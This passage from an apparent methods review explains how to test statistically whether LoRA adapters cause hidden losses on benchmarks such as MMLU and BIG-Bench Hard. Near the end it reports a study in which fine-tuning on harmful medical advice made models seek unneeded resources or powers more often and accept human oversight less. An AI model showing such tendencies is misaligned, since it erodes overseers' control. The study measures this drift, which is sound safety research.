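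The MMLU loss is real. The unpaired method gives a standard error of 0.64 points, so the 2.6-point drop is about four standard errors, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 3.8 points. The loss would also be significant in a paired test, even in the least favourable case, where all 9,183 answers flipped between right and wrong. The net loss of 239 answers would then still be 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

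Some of the change may come from QLoRA's 4-bit compression, because Chargeishvili doesn't say whether the starting model was also compressed for this comparison. When Kübler and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits without any fine-tuning, its MMLU-Pro score fell by 1.5 points. Which questions the test included is also unclear. Chargeishvili calls the 9,183 questions the full test set, but the standard MMLU test set has 14,042.

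The other two losses, on GSM8K and HumanEval, can't be significant however the flips were distributed. The strongest possible evidence for a real GSM8K loss is three problems flipping from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, which has a one-sided p-value of 1/8, or 0.125. For HumanEval, it is one flip to wrong and none to right, which has a p-value of 0.5.

Those losses may still matter. At a flip rate of 10 percent, a one-sided test on 200 GSM8K problems has 80 percent power only if the true drop is at least 5.6 points. With HumanEval's 164 problems, the drop must be at least 6.1 points. The adapter could therefore have lowered the model's arithmetic or programming score by several points without producing a significant result. To show that a loss is small enough to ignore, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which requires choosing in advance the largest loss that counts as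 harmless.

The MMLU loss may still be "minimal" for a physicist who only wants Form code, since it is about 5 percent of the starting model's advantage over guessing among four options. But that loss has at least been measured. The larger question is whether the similar-looking figures for GSM8K and HumanEval mask a loss that nobody has measured.

### Losses hidden by gains

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. If an adapter breaks 20 correct answers on a 250-question subtask and fixes 20 wrong ones, the score does not change and the McNemar test correctly finds no difference in accuracy, but a user who depended on the answers that broke is worse off.

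Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that averages are a poor measure of forgetting because, for example, remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They measure forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right.

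On multiple-choice tests, some of these flips come from guessing, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the lucky ones. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. On average, each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the expected forgetting from guesswork:

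chance forgetting = (1 − a before) × (1 − a after) / (k − 1)

The adjusted figure is the observed forgetting minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative. The estimate for backward transfer is the same, so the correction subtracts equal amounts from both.

Harmon and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80 to 70 percent. They take the observed forgetting to be 10 percent and report an adjusted figure of "about 6%", but their formula gives 8 percent, because chance forgetting is 0.20 × 0.30/3, or 2 percent.

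The example also assumes that no question went from wrong to right, although the same formula predicts that 2 percent would do so by luck. In a more natural version, 12 percent of questions would go from right to wrong and 2 percent from wrong to right. The score would still fall by 10 points, and after the correction, forgetting would be 10 percent and backward transfer would be zero.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes guesses before and after training are independent, and also that a question the model guessed at before training is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. In practice, the questions a model can't answer are mostly the same both times. Suppose an unchanged model knows 60 percent of the answers on a four-option test and guesses afresh at the rest on every run. It scores 70 percent on average, and between two runs 7.5 percent of the questions (0.4 ×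 0.25 × 0.75) go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 3 percent, so the unchanged model appears to have forgotten 4.5 percent of the test.

### What Harmon and colleagues found

The study covered almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks, including BBH. The models were public releases rather than adapters trained for the experiment, so the amounts may not apply to LoRA. The table shows some of the adjusted results as percentages of questions.

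| Training | Questions | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, further pretraining on code | All | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction tuning | All | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | All | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| s1.1-14B, reasoning training on a small dataset | Liberal arts | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Losses and gains nearly cancel in most of these rows. Comparing averages would show almost no effect from instruction tuning on Llama, although more than a fifth of its answers changed even after the correction.

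Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than much earlier research had led them to expect. Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Instruction tuning and reasoning training of base models also caused low to moderate forgetting in most categories, with larger gains in mathematics and logic. Reasoning training on small datasets changed instruction-tuned models little, while large datasets gave mixed results. Larger models usually forgot less. Blending the weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting.

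The high forgetting on culture was measured on only two BBH subtasks, sports understanding and movie recommendation, so it is a narrow basis for conclusions about cultural knowledge. Harmon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may lose an answer even though it still has the underlying knowledge.

### Flips in unchanged models

Some answers flip even when the model hasn't changed, so a count of flips alone doesn't show that fine-tuning had an effect. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same command and sampling turned off, which should have produced the same answers both times. No BBH answers flipped, but 6.6 percent of answers flipped on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems that require long solutions. On a different type of graphics processor, 1.3 percent of BBH answers flipped. Across all six benchmarks, rerunning the model or changing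 the hardware or software flipped between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of answers. None of these changes significantly lowered accuracy.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's intermediate results with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference can change one word of an answer, which may then change everything after it.

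Random sampling produces many more flips. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, about 20 percent of the same model's MMLU-Pro answers flipped between runs. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, so some of the forgetting and backward transfer they report must come from sampling. One of their results suggests that this share can be small in a strong model. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they believe training had barely changed, showed 1.3 percent forgetting and 1.4 percent backward transfer after the correction. Smaller models are less certain of their answers, so sampling alone probably causes more forgetting and backward transfer in them.

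Random flips make real changes harder to detect, but they do not invalidate the McNemar test, because they are as likely to be gains as losses. A high flip rate alone is therefore not evidence of damage. Kübler and colleagues found a flip rate of 8.7 percent in one compressed Llama model with no loss of accuracy, and 9.0 percent in the version that lost 0.79 points.

To show that an adapter has caused hidden losses, researchers should run the starting model twice under the same conditions. If 4 percent of answers flip between those runs and 15 percent flip when the adapter is attached, the adapter has changed the model's answers even if the average score is the same. Some of the extra flips may still be on borderline questions, where any small change would flip the answer.

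Averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval, for models that solve about half the problems, Wang estimates that a difference must be about 11 points to be significant with the unpaired method and 8 points with the paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

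When models answer each question several times, the researcher should average each model's scores on that question, then compare the models' averages question by question. Kübler and colleagues point out that pooling repeated answers as if they were extra questions could make any difference look significant, since a hundred identical reruns would multiply every loss and gain by a hundred without adding information. Miller argues that turning sampling off is a poor substitute for averaging, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make its results vary more from question to question.

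Averaging should help most when the two models are closely related, as an adapted model and its starting model are. On software repair tasks, Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and found that the data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the standard error to about a quarter, so the same 500 tasks could reveal a change about a quarter as large.

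## Judging many small changes at once, and showing that no harm was done

A researcher who tests an adapter on BBH usually wants to know which of the 27 subtasks changed. If the adapter changed nothing, testing each subtask at the 5 percent level would still produce up to 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75 percent.

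These are upper limits because an exact McNemar test counts whole flips, so its false-alarm rate is usually below 5 percent. If every subtask had 25 flips, each test would give a false alarm only 2.2 percent of the time. We would then expect about 0.6 false alarms across the 27 subtasks, with a 45 percent chance of at least one. One significant drop among 27 subtasks is therefore weak evidence of harm.

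### Correcting for 27 tests

The table shows invented results for one adapter. It lists the seven subtasks with the lowest one-sided p-values, each with 250 questions. The other 20 subtasks all have p-values above 0.05.

| Subtask | Lost | Gained | Change (points) | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 5 | −7.6 | 0.00027 | 0.00185 | 0.00185 |
| B | 22 | 6 | −6.4 | 0.00186 | 0.00192 | 0.00370 |
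| C | 17 | 4 | −5.2 | 0.00360 | 0.00200 | 0.00556 |
| D | 22 | 8 | −5.6 | 0.00806 | 0.00208 | 0.00741 |
| E | 17 | 5 | −4.8 | 0.00845 | 0.00217 | 0.00926 |
| F | 18 | 7 | −4.4 | 0.02164 | 0.00227 | 0.01111 |
| G | 20 | 10 | −4.0 | 0.04937 | 0.00238 | 0.01296 |

Without a correction, all seven drops are significant at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.05/27, or about 0.00185. Only the drop on subtask A has a p-value below that limit. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

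Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/27, the next with 0.05/26, the next with 0.05/25, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Subtasks A and B pass and C fails, so Holm detects two drops, including the one on B that narrowly missed the Bonferroni limit.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with a limit of k × 0.05/27, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here the largest is E's, so the correction flags A to E, including D, even though D is over its own limit. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

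Benjamini-Hochberg works well for finding subtasks to examine more closely, and *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends it for exploratory work. Holm is better for a published claim that an adapter damaged a particular skill.

Either correction makes real drops harder to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied Bonferroni to 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that each comparison needed about 2.1 times as many questions. For 27 one-sided tests with 80 percent power, the factor is about 2.3. On a 250-question subtask with a flip rate of 10 percent, this raises the smallest drop that a test can reliably detect from about 5 points to 7.5.

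The researcher also has to decide which tests count towards the total. Someone who trains three adapters and tests each on 27 subtasks has run 81 tests, even if they report only the worst adapter. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrected for all 28 pairs of systems on each benchmark, including pairs left out of its tables, so the size of the correction didn't depend on which systems looked interesting.

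*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library for these calculations. It reads the per-question results that common testing programs save, runs paired tests, and applies the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the comparisons. Chandrahas used it to reanalyse the MMLU scores of nine well-known models. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Only total scores were public, so the library had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. With a paired test, some of those three gaps might have been significant.

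### Combining the subtasks

A single test of the whole suite needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but the best way to combine the subtask results depends on how the damage is spread across the subtasks.

Pooling combines the losses and gains from all subtasks in one McNemar test. With 6,511 questions and a flip rate of 10 percent, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy is 0.39 points, so the test has 80 percent power to detect a true drop of about one point. Pooling works well for a small loss spread across the suite but is poorly suited to a loss in one subtask, because the other subtasks dilute it.

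Gains on other subtasks can also hide the losses. Suppose the other 20 subtasks in the invented example lost 210 answers and gained 290. The whole suite then has 350 losses and 335 gains, a drop of 0.2 points with a p-value of about 0.30. The pooled result is not significant, although five subtasks have drops that remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

A second approach is to average the 27 changes and estimate the standard error from their spread. If the changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 4/√27, or 0.77 points, and the average must fall by about 1.3 points to be significant. A drop of about 0.65 points is enough for the pooled test because its result applies only to these 27 subtasks. The second approach treats the subtasks as a sample of reasoning tasks in general, so its standard error also includes how much the effect varies from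 task to task.

At a flip rate of 10 percent, noise alone gives the changes on 250-question subtasks a standard deviation of about 2 points. An observed standard deviation of 4 points would mean that the adapter affected some subtasks quite differently from others, even if the average change was zero.

Counting how many subtask scores fell is simpler still. If fine-tuning had no effect, each score would be as likely to fall as to rise, leaving out ties. Even falls on 18 of 27 subtasks are not significant (one-sided p = 0.061), though falls on 19 would be. Counting can reveal small losses across many subtasks, but it gives a 0.4-point drop the same weight as a 10-point one.

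Kübler and colleagues propose two alternatives to their pooled test. The max-drop test looks for damage in one place:

1. For each task, calculate (b − c)/√(b + c), where b is the number of losses and c the number of gains. This measures the drop in standard deviations.
2. Take the largest value.
3. Simulate the whole suite many times, with every flip a fair coin toss, and record the largest value each time.
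4. The p-value is the share of simulations whose largest value is at least as big as the real one.

The simulation accounts for the researcher having picked the worst task out of many. In the invented example, subtask A has a value of 19/√29, about 3.5, and the p-value is below 0.01.

Fisher's method combines the separate p-values into the sum −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …). With 27 independent tests and no real change, the sum exceeds 72.2 at most 5 percent of the time. Subtasks A to G alone contribute 73.1, so the result is significant regardless of the other 20 p-values.

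In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, pooling was the most sensitive method when every task got slightly worse, max-drop was the most sensitive when only one did, and Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases. They suggest flagging a model if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05. This could raise the false-alarm rate as high as 15 percent, though it was lower in their simulations.

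In one of their real comparisons, they stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 8 bits and tested it on six benchmarks. The total score fell by only 0.11 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.21. But max-drop and Fisher's method both gave about 0.013, mainly because the model lost 17 correct answers and gained 4 on GPQA's science questions. Gains on the much larger MMLU-Pro had offset that loss in the pooled count.

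### Related subtasks

Fisher's method and the count of subtasks whose scores fell both assume that the subtasks provide independent evidence. This is doubtful for BBH's three versions of logical deduction and its three versions of tracking shuffled objects. For example, an adapter that changes how the model writes its answer to an ordering puzzle will probably affect all three versions of logical deduction.

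Suppose the 18 subtasks that fell include all six of these. Counting each family once leaves 14 falls among 23 task types, and the p-value rises from 0.061 to 0.20. It is safer to combine the versions before testing the 23 types. Another option is to resample whole families when calculating a confidence interval, which evalci supports.

The results can also depend on how the suite is divided into tasks. Kübler and colleagues treated their version of BBH as a single task of 5,761 questions. Splitting it into subtasks would leave their pooled p-value unchanged but could change the other two, so researchers should decide how to divide the suite before looking at the results.

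Luck alone can make the largest losses appear on the subtasks where the starting model scored highest, because an unusually lucky score is likely to be followed by a lower one. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* found that languages with low starting scores gained more, and checked whether luck explained this by measuring starting scores on one benchmark and gains on another. The pattern remained on all but one benchmark.

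### Showing that a loss is small

A test that finds no significant drop doesn't show that the adapter is harmless. Suppose that on a 250-question subtask, a model with the adapter gets 16 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 9 right that it used to get wrong. The drop is 2.8 points, which is not significant (p = 0.11). But the 90 percent interval for the change runs from −6.1 to +0.5 points, so the adapter could still have done serious damage.

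In an equivalence test, the researcher starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to ignore, and looks for evidence against it. They choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and calculate a 90 percent interval for the change. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, the models count as equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90 percent because the researcher is running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each end. Someone who only cares about harm can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the lower end is above −2.

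At a flip rate of 10 percent, one 250-question subtask gives an interval of about ±3.3 points around the observed change, which is too wide to rule out a drop larger than a 2-point margin even if the score didn't change. Pooling about 6,500 questions narrows the interval to ±0.65 points. An observed drop of 1 point would then have an interval from about −1.65 to −0.35, so the drop would be statistically significant but smaller than the margin.

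*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports that four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but that all the differences were within the chosen margin of 10 points. The largest difference was 4.8 points. Many users would care about a loss of that size, so a statement that two models are equivalent means little without the margin.

Passing the pooled test also doesn't show that every subtask is unharmed. To claim that none lost more than 2 points, a researcher would have to test each one separately, and 250 questions per subtask are too few at this flip rate. Even if the adapter did no harm, a non-inferiority test on a single subtask reaches 80 percent power only if the margin is at least about 5 points.

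Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions an equivalence test needs if there is no true difference. The formula is the same as for detecting a drop at flip rate f, with the margin m in place of the size of the drop:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f/m²

Using flip rates from published comparisons of compressed models, Singh estimates that BBH typically needs 681 questions for a 2-point margin. The formula gives the intended 80 percent power for a non-inferiority test, but only 60 percent for an equivalence test, which can fail at either end of the interval. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula restores 80 percent power and raises the BBH figure to about 940 questions. At a flip rate of 10 percent, which may be more realistic for an adapter, the figure is about 2,140.

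A small real loss greatly increases the number of questions the test needs. If the true drop is 1 point and the margin is 2, only 1 point separates them. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the test needs about 6,200 questions, almost all of BBH.

Singh applied the 2-point margin to 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among the newer comparisons, 17 percent passed the equivalence test, 6 percent showed a significant difference, and 78 percent had too few questions to establish either. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had done little or no harm, and none was based on a numerical margin set in advance. These results are for compression, but a claim that an adapter causes "minimal degradation" also needs a margin set in advance and enough questions to test it.

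Researchers who can't agree on a margin can report the smallest one their data support. For a pooled BBH drop of 0.3 points with an interval of ±0.65, that margin is 0.95 points. Readers can then decide whether a loss of that size matters to them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a different kind of measurement.

### One adapter or the whole recipe

The tests so far can show that a particular adapter did harm, but not that its training recipe does harm, because using the same recipe with a new seed produces a different adapter. The seed sets the random starting values in A and the order of the training examples.

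Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to train models to reason in Greek. They ran one recipe three times on a Qwen model with 36 billion weights, changing only the random seed, and tested each result on 1,000 Greek questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured by comparing single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions. The usual error bar for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of questions, so it would not have revealed the variation between seeds.

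Much of the low score seems to come from the format of the answers. In that run, 41 percent of answers lacked the final line specified in the prompt, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, a standard deviation of 4.4 points with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

If the standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, comparing two recipes with 90 percent power would take about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a 6.3-point difference, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference. Comparing a recipe with its starting model takes fewer seeds, because the starting model doesn't vary with the seed. Even so, a one-sided test with 80 percent power would need about 30 seeds to detect an average drop of 2 points. If the standard deviation were 1 point, four seeds would be enough.

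Scores vary between random seeds much more on some tasks than on others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on standard language tasks with five seeds each, and scores on the least stable task had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. These were scores on the target tasks, so they don't show how much side effects vary. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

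Each trained adapter counts as one observation for a claim about the recipe, however many questions it is tested on. Suppose adapters trained with three different seeds change the pooled BBH score by −3, −1 and +1 points. At a flip rate of 10 percent, all three changes are statistically significant, so two adapters did harm and one helped. The average change is −1 point, but its 95 percent interval runs from about −6 to +4, so the recipe's usual effect is still unknown.

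It also helps to publish every seed's result, because a few failed runs can lower an average. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds for each. Three comparisons showed a gap between the methods, and at least 76 percent of each gap remained after the researchers dropped the best and worst fifth of the seeds. In one of them, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so LoRA's disadvantage there did not come from a few failed runs.

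### Controls and known changes

A researcher can run the starting model twice to measure random flips, and can also train a control adapter on neutral data. The control should have the same settings, number of examples and answer length as the real adapter, but without the content suspected of causing side effects. For a medical adapter, the neutral data might be ordinary questions and answers on many subjects.

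The difference in scores between the medical adapter and the starting model is the side effect that a user will experience, and the difference between the medical adapter and the neutral adapter is the part that comes from the medical content. If both adapters lose 4 points on BBH, changing the medical data probably won't help, and the researcher should look at the training settings or the answer format.

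*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to build such checks into an experiment. Kaplan tested several inference optimizations for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 220 prompts covering five kinds of task. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 7. The original model answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan compared each optimized version's rating with the average of the original's two ratings.

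He included two comparisons in which the true difference was zero. One compared the original model's two sets of answers, which differed by −0.05 rating points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The other compared the original with a faster method of generating text that, in theory, gives each possible answer the same probability. The difference was +0.05 points. During development, this second comparison had exposed two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. For LoRA, an untrained adapter could provide the same kind of check. Because B starts at zero, the adapter should leave the model unchanged, so any consistent difference in scores would point to a software fault.

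Kaplan also included two versions he already knew were worse, to check that the method could detect a real loss. It detected both, though the losses were much larger than he had predicted. He set an equivalence margin of 0.3 rating points before the run. Storing the weights at 4 bits passed, with a change of +0.01 points, while storing them at 3 bits lowered the rating by 0.70 points.

He also reports the design's precision, with an interval of about ±0.11 points for all 220 prompts together and about ±0.3 for a single kind of task. Narrowing the overall interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts. This precision matters because the 3-bit loss was 0.09 points on simple arithmetic and 1.11 on hard problems. The arithmetic figure is weak evidence of safety because the original model's answers to those prompts all received the top rating, so the ratings could not show small differences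 in quality.

A second paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), applies the approach to LoRA adapters. It measures changes in a model's tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources than its task needs. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100 percent. Every version had the same amount of training. The version trained only on correct advice was the neutral control.

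In the control, training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points relative to the original model. Without this control, someone comparing the model trained on harmful advice with the original would have attributed that drop to the harmful advice.

Each version answered every question twice. On self-interest, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The table shows what the test could detect at known doses. It gives the change in how often Qwen declined unnecessary resources or powers, in percentage points from the 0 percent version.

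| Share of harmful answers | Step-by-step reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the design could detect a change of about 3 points, and the 75 percent version passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. The same adapter had produced a 30-point change with reasoning off, so an equivalence result applies only to the settings used in the test. Kaplan trained most doses only once, but a second seed at 100 percent gave a change of −12.4 points with reasoning on, close to the first result.

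Kaplan chose which tendencies to study after a smaller preliminary run that covered seven of them. In that run, the overall score did not reveal a large change confined to a few dimensions. The 100 percent version's overall score fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), which is no clear change. But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its acceptance of human oversight by about 16, though the evidence for the second drop was borderline.

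Picking the largest of seven changes tends to exaggerate its size, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment. The drop in self-interest was smaller but still clear, at 12 points (interval 8 to 17). A researcher who finds a drop on a BBH subtask can likewise write new questions of that type and retest the adapter.

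## What BIG-Bench Hard results show about adapters

To measure side effects with BBH, a researcher would train an adapter on data from outside the suite, test the model with and without it on the same prompts, and publish all the subtask scores for both. Published BBH results for adapters can fall short of this in two ways. If the training data came from BBH, the scores measure how well the model can learn BBH. If the researchers compared several adapters but left out the starting model, the scores show which adapter did best, but not whether any of them raised or lowered the model's performance.

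### Adapters trained on BBH questions

Akyürek and colleagues trained adapters on BBH itself, with a method called test-time training. The model trains briefly on a few solved examples of a task just before it answers new questions of the same kind. For each subtask, they followed these steps with Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Draw ten questions at random, with their answers, and keep the rest for testing (240 on most subtasks).
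2. Build training prompts in which nine of the ten serve as solved examples and the model has to answer the tenth. Vary the order of the examples 40 times.
3. Train a new LoRA adapter of rank 64 on these prompts.
4. Test the adapted model on the remaining questions, with the ten examples in the prompt.

The average over the 27 subtasks rose from 50.5 percent, with examples in the prompt but no training, to 57.8 percent with trained adapters. Both figures are averages over five seeds, each with a different draw of ten examples, and have standard errors of about 0.2 points, so the gain is real. It depended heavily on the form of the training prompts. When the adapters were trained on the ten questions one at a time, without other examples in the prompt, the average reached only 51.5 percent.

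Each adapter was tested only on the subtask it had trained on, so these gains and losses are all on the target task. Scores fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent on Boolean expressions and by 2 to 5 points on penguins in a table. Thirteen subtasks changed by less than 2 points and twelve gained more, with the largest gain on Dyck languages, in which the model closes a sequence of brackets. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that Boolean expressions did not improve because they need step-by-step calculation, whereas the experiment used direct answers.

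Akyürek and colleagues also trained one shared adapter on the examples from all the subtasks. It did better than the separate adapters, but its score varied more from seed to seed, with a standard error of 0.72 points. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, a shared adapter solved seven fewer of 80 puzzles than separate ones did. They attribute the difference to the form of the tasks. All ARC puzzles look alike, so training on one can interfere with another, while BBH subtasks have different written instructions and many of them benefit from being trained together.

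The shared adapter's results are therefore evidence of transfer within BBH, but they don't measure side effects, because the training data included examples of every subtask. A gain on snarks, for example, could have come from the ten snarks examples. Researchers could measure side effects by training each adapter on one subtask and testing it on the other 26, which would give a matrix like the one Krishna and colleagues built from their nine datasets.

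### Adapters trained on mixtures of tasks

In *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026) trained adapters for Llama-2-7B on data from outside BBH. They used 30,000 examples from Flan-v2, a large collection of instruction data, spread evenly over ten kinds of task such as translation and commonsense reasoning. They then tested the adapted model on BBH with three solved examples in the prompt.

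The paper compares plain LoRA with three designs that combine several low-rank modules: MMoELoRA, HydraLoRA and the paper's own mtLoRA. These three use a small network, called a router, to weight each module for a given input. The BBH averages were 34.4 percent for plain LoRA, 35.4 for MMoELoRA, 36.9 for HydraLoRA and 38.5 for mtLoRA. The comparison leaves out Llama-2-7B without an adapter, so we can't tell from these scores whether any of the adapters improved or worsened the model's performance.

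*CD-LoRA*, by Zha, Liu and colleagues (2026), has the same gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on twelve tasks, including sentiment analysis, commonsense questions and school mathematics, and used no BBH data. They then tested four adapter designs on BBH without solved examples. The averages ranged from 51.7 to 53.3 percent. The paper gives no figures for the starting model, plain LoRA or individual subtasks. Both studies compared adapter designs, and could also have measured side effects with one more test run, on the starting model.

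The gaps between designs in BBH averages may also depend on the random seed. With all questions pooled, Zha and colleagues' best design beat their worst by 1.8 points. At a flip rate of 10 percent, that is more than four standard deviations, so these two adapters almost certainly differ in accuracy. But the study used a single fixed seed by default, and a new seed might have closed the gap. Tian and colleagues ran three seeds, and the BBH average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points for one version of HydraLoRA and 0.4 or less for the versions of mtLoRA. If Zha and colleagues' designs vary as much as that version of HydraLoRA did, two single runs of the same design would often differ by 2 points.

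### A perfect score on formal fallacies

Tian and colleagues published all 27 subtask scores for their four designs. The table shows some of them, in percent.

| Subtask | Plain LoRA | MMoELoRA | HydraLoRA | mtLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | 100.0 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 72.5 | 70.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
| Movie recommendation | 61.9 | 69.6 | 36.8 | 84.2 |
| Web of lies | 50.6 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
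| Object counting | 39.3 | 37.7 | 40.9 | 38.9 |
| Logical deduction (seven) | 20.2 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 28.3 |
| Temporal sequences | 4.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 2.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |

In the formal fallacies subtask, the model reads an argument and answers "valid" or "invalid". Llama-2-7B with plain LoRA got every question right, but it scored below 30 percent on twelve other subtasks. It also did no better than guessing on web of lies, in which the model uses what others say to work out whether a person is telling the truth. Given these other scores, the model probably had not mastered deductive logic.

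The scoring rule may be responsible. If the scoring program only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the output, it would accept "invalid" for every question, because "invalid" contains "valid". A model that always answered "invalid" would then score 100 percent, and MMoELoRA's 95.5 percent would mean that it called 11 invalid arguments valid. This is a guess, but checking the raw outputs would settle it.

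Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because they should have raised scores on the other subtasks too, and multistep arithmetic stayed at 2.4 percent. One reason to suspect a leak is that an appendix refers to adapters "trained on BBH", though the description of the experiment names only Flan-v2.

The scores on temporal sequences suggest another scoring problem. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, but all four designs scored below 9 percent. The program probably couldn't read most of their answers.

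Errors like these can create false side effects. Under the suspected rule, an adapter that changed the model's habitual answer from "invalid" to "valid" would lower the formal fallacies score from 100 percent to about 50, even though the model had not assessed the arguments before or after the change. Without formal fallacies, plain LoRA's average falls from 34.4 to 31.9 percent and mtLoRA's from 38.5 to 36.2. mtLoRA still leads, but neither average is a reliable measure of reasoning.

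### Which subtask differences are significant

Each score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 247 (250 minus the three examples in the prompt), so the scores seem to come from a single run of each design. Tian and colleagues don't give flip counts, but the totals are enough to judge some of the differences.

- **Boolean expressions:** HydraLoRA answered 234 questions correctly and plain LoRA 179. They got 13 and 68 wrong, so at most 81 answers can have flipped. Even then, the difference of 55 is more than six standard deviations, so it is real.
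- **Object counting:** HydraLoRA answered 101 correctly and plain LoRA 97. Even four gains and no losses would give a one-sided p-value of 0.0625, so this difference can't be significant.
- **Logical deduction with seven objects:** mtLoRA answered 70 correctly and plain LoRA 50. In a two-sided test, this is significant if no more than about 90 answers flipped. With a Bonferroni correction for 27 subtasks, the limit is about 40 flips, which is unlikely for two models this close to guessing.

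Adapters with similar BBH averages can score very differently on individual subtasks. On movie recommendation, mtLoRA scored 47 points higher than HydraLoRA, although their averages differ by only 1.6 points. Both designs had the same starting model and training data, so the choice of adapter design can change a subtask score by this much, at least under this scoring.

The 5.3-point loss on Boolean expressions in Akyürek and colleagues' experiment is harder to judge. It is an average over five seeds, but each seed set aside only ten of the 250 questions, so the five tests used almost the same questions and the effective sample is closer to 240 than to 1,200. For a single run, the loss is 2.6 standard deviations at a flip rate of 10 percent and 1.8 at a flip rate of 20 percent. Averaging over seeds makes the evidence somewhat stronger, but this was the largest loss among 27 subtasks, and a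 two-sided test that corrects for that would require about 3.1 standard deviations. A real loss is plausible, and the seed-by-seed scores would show how consistent it was.

### Evidence from training without adapters

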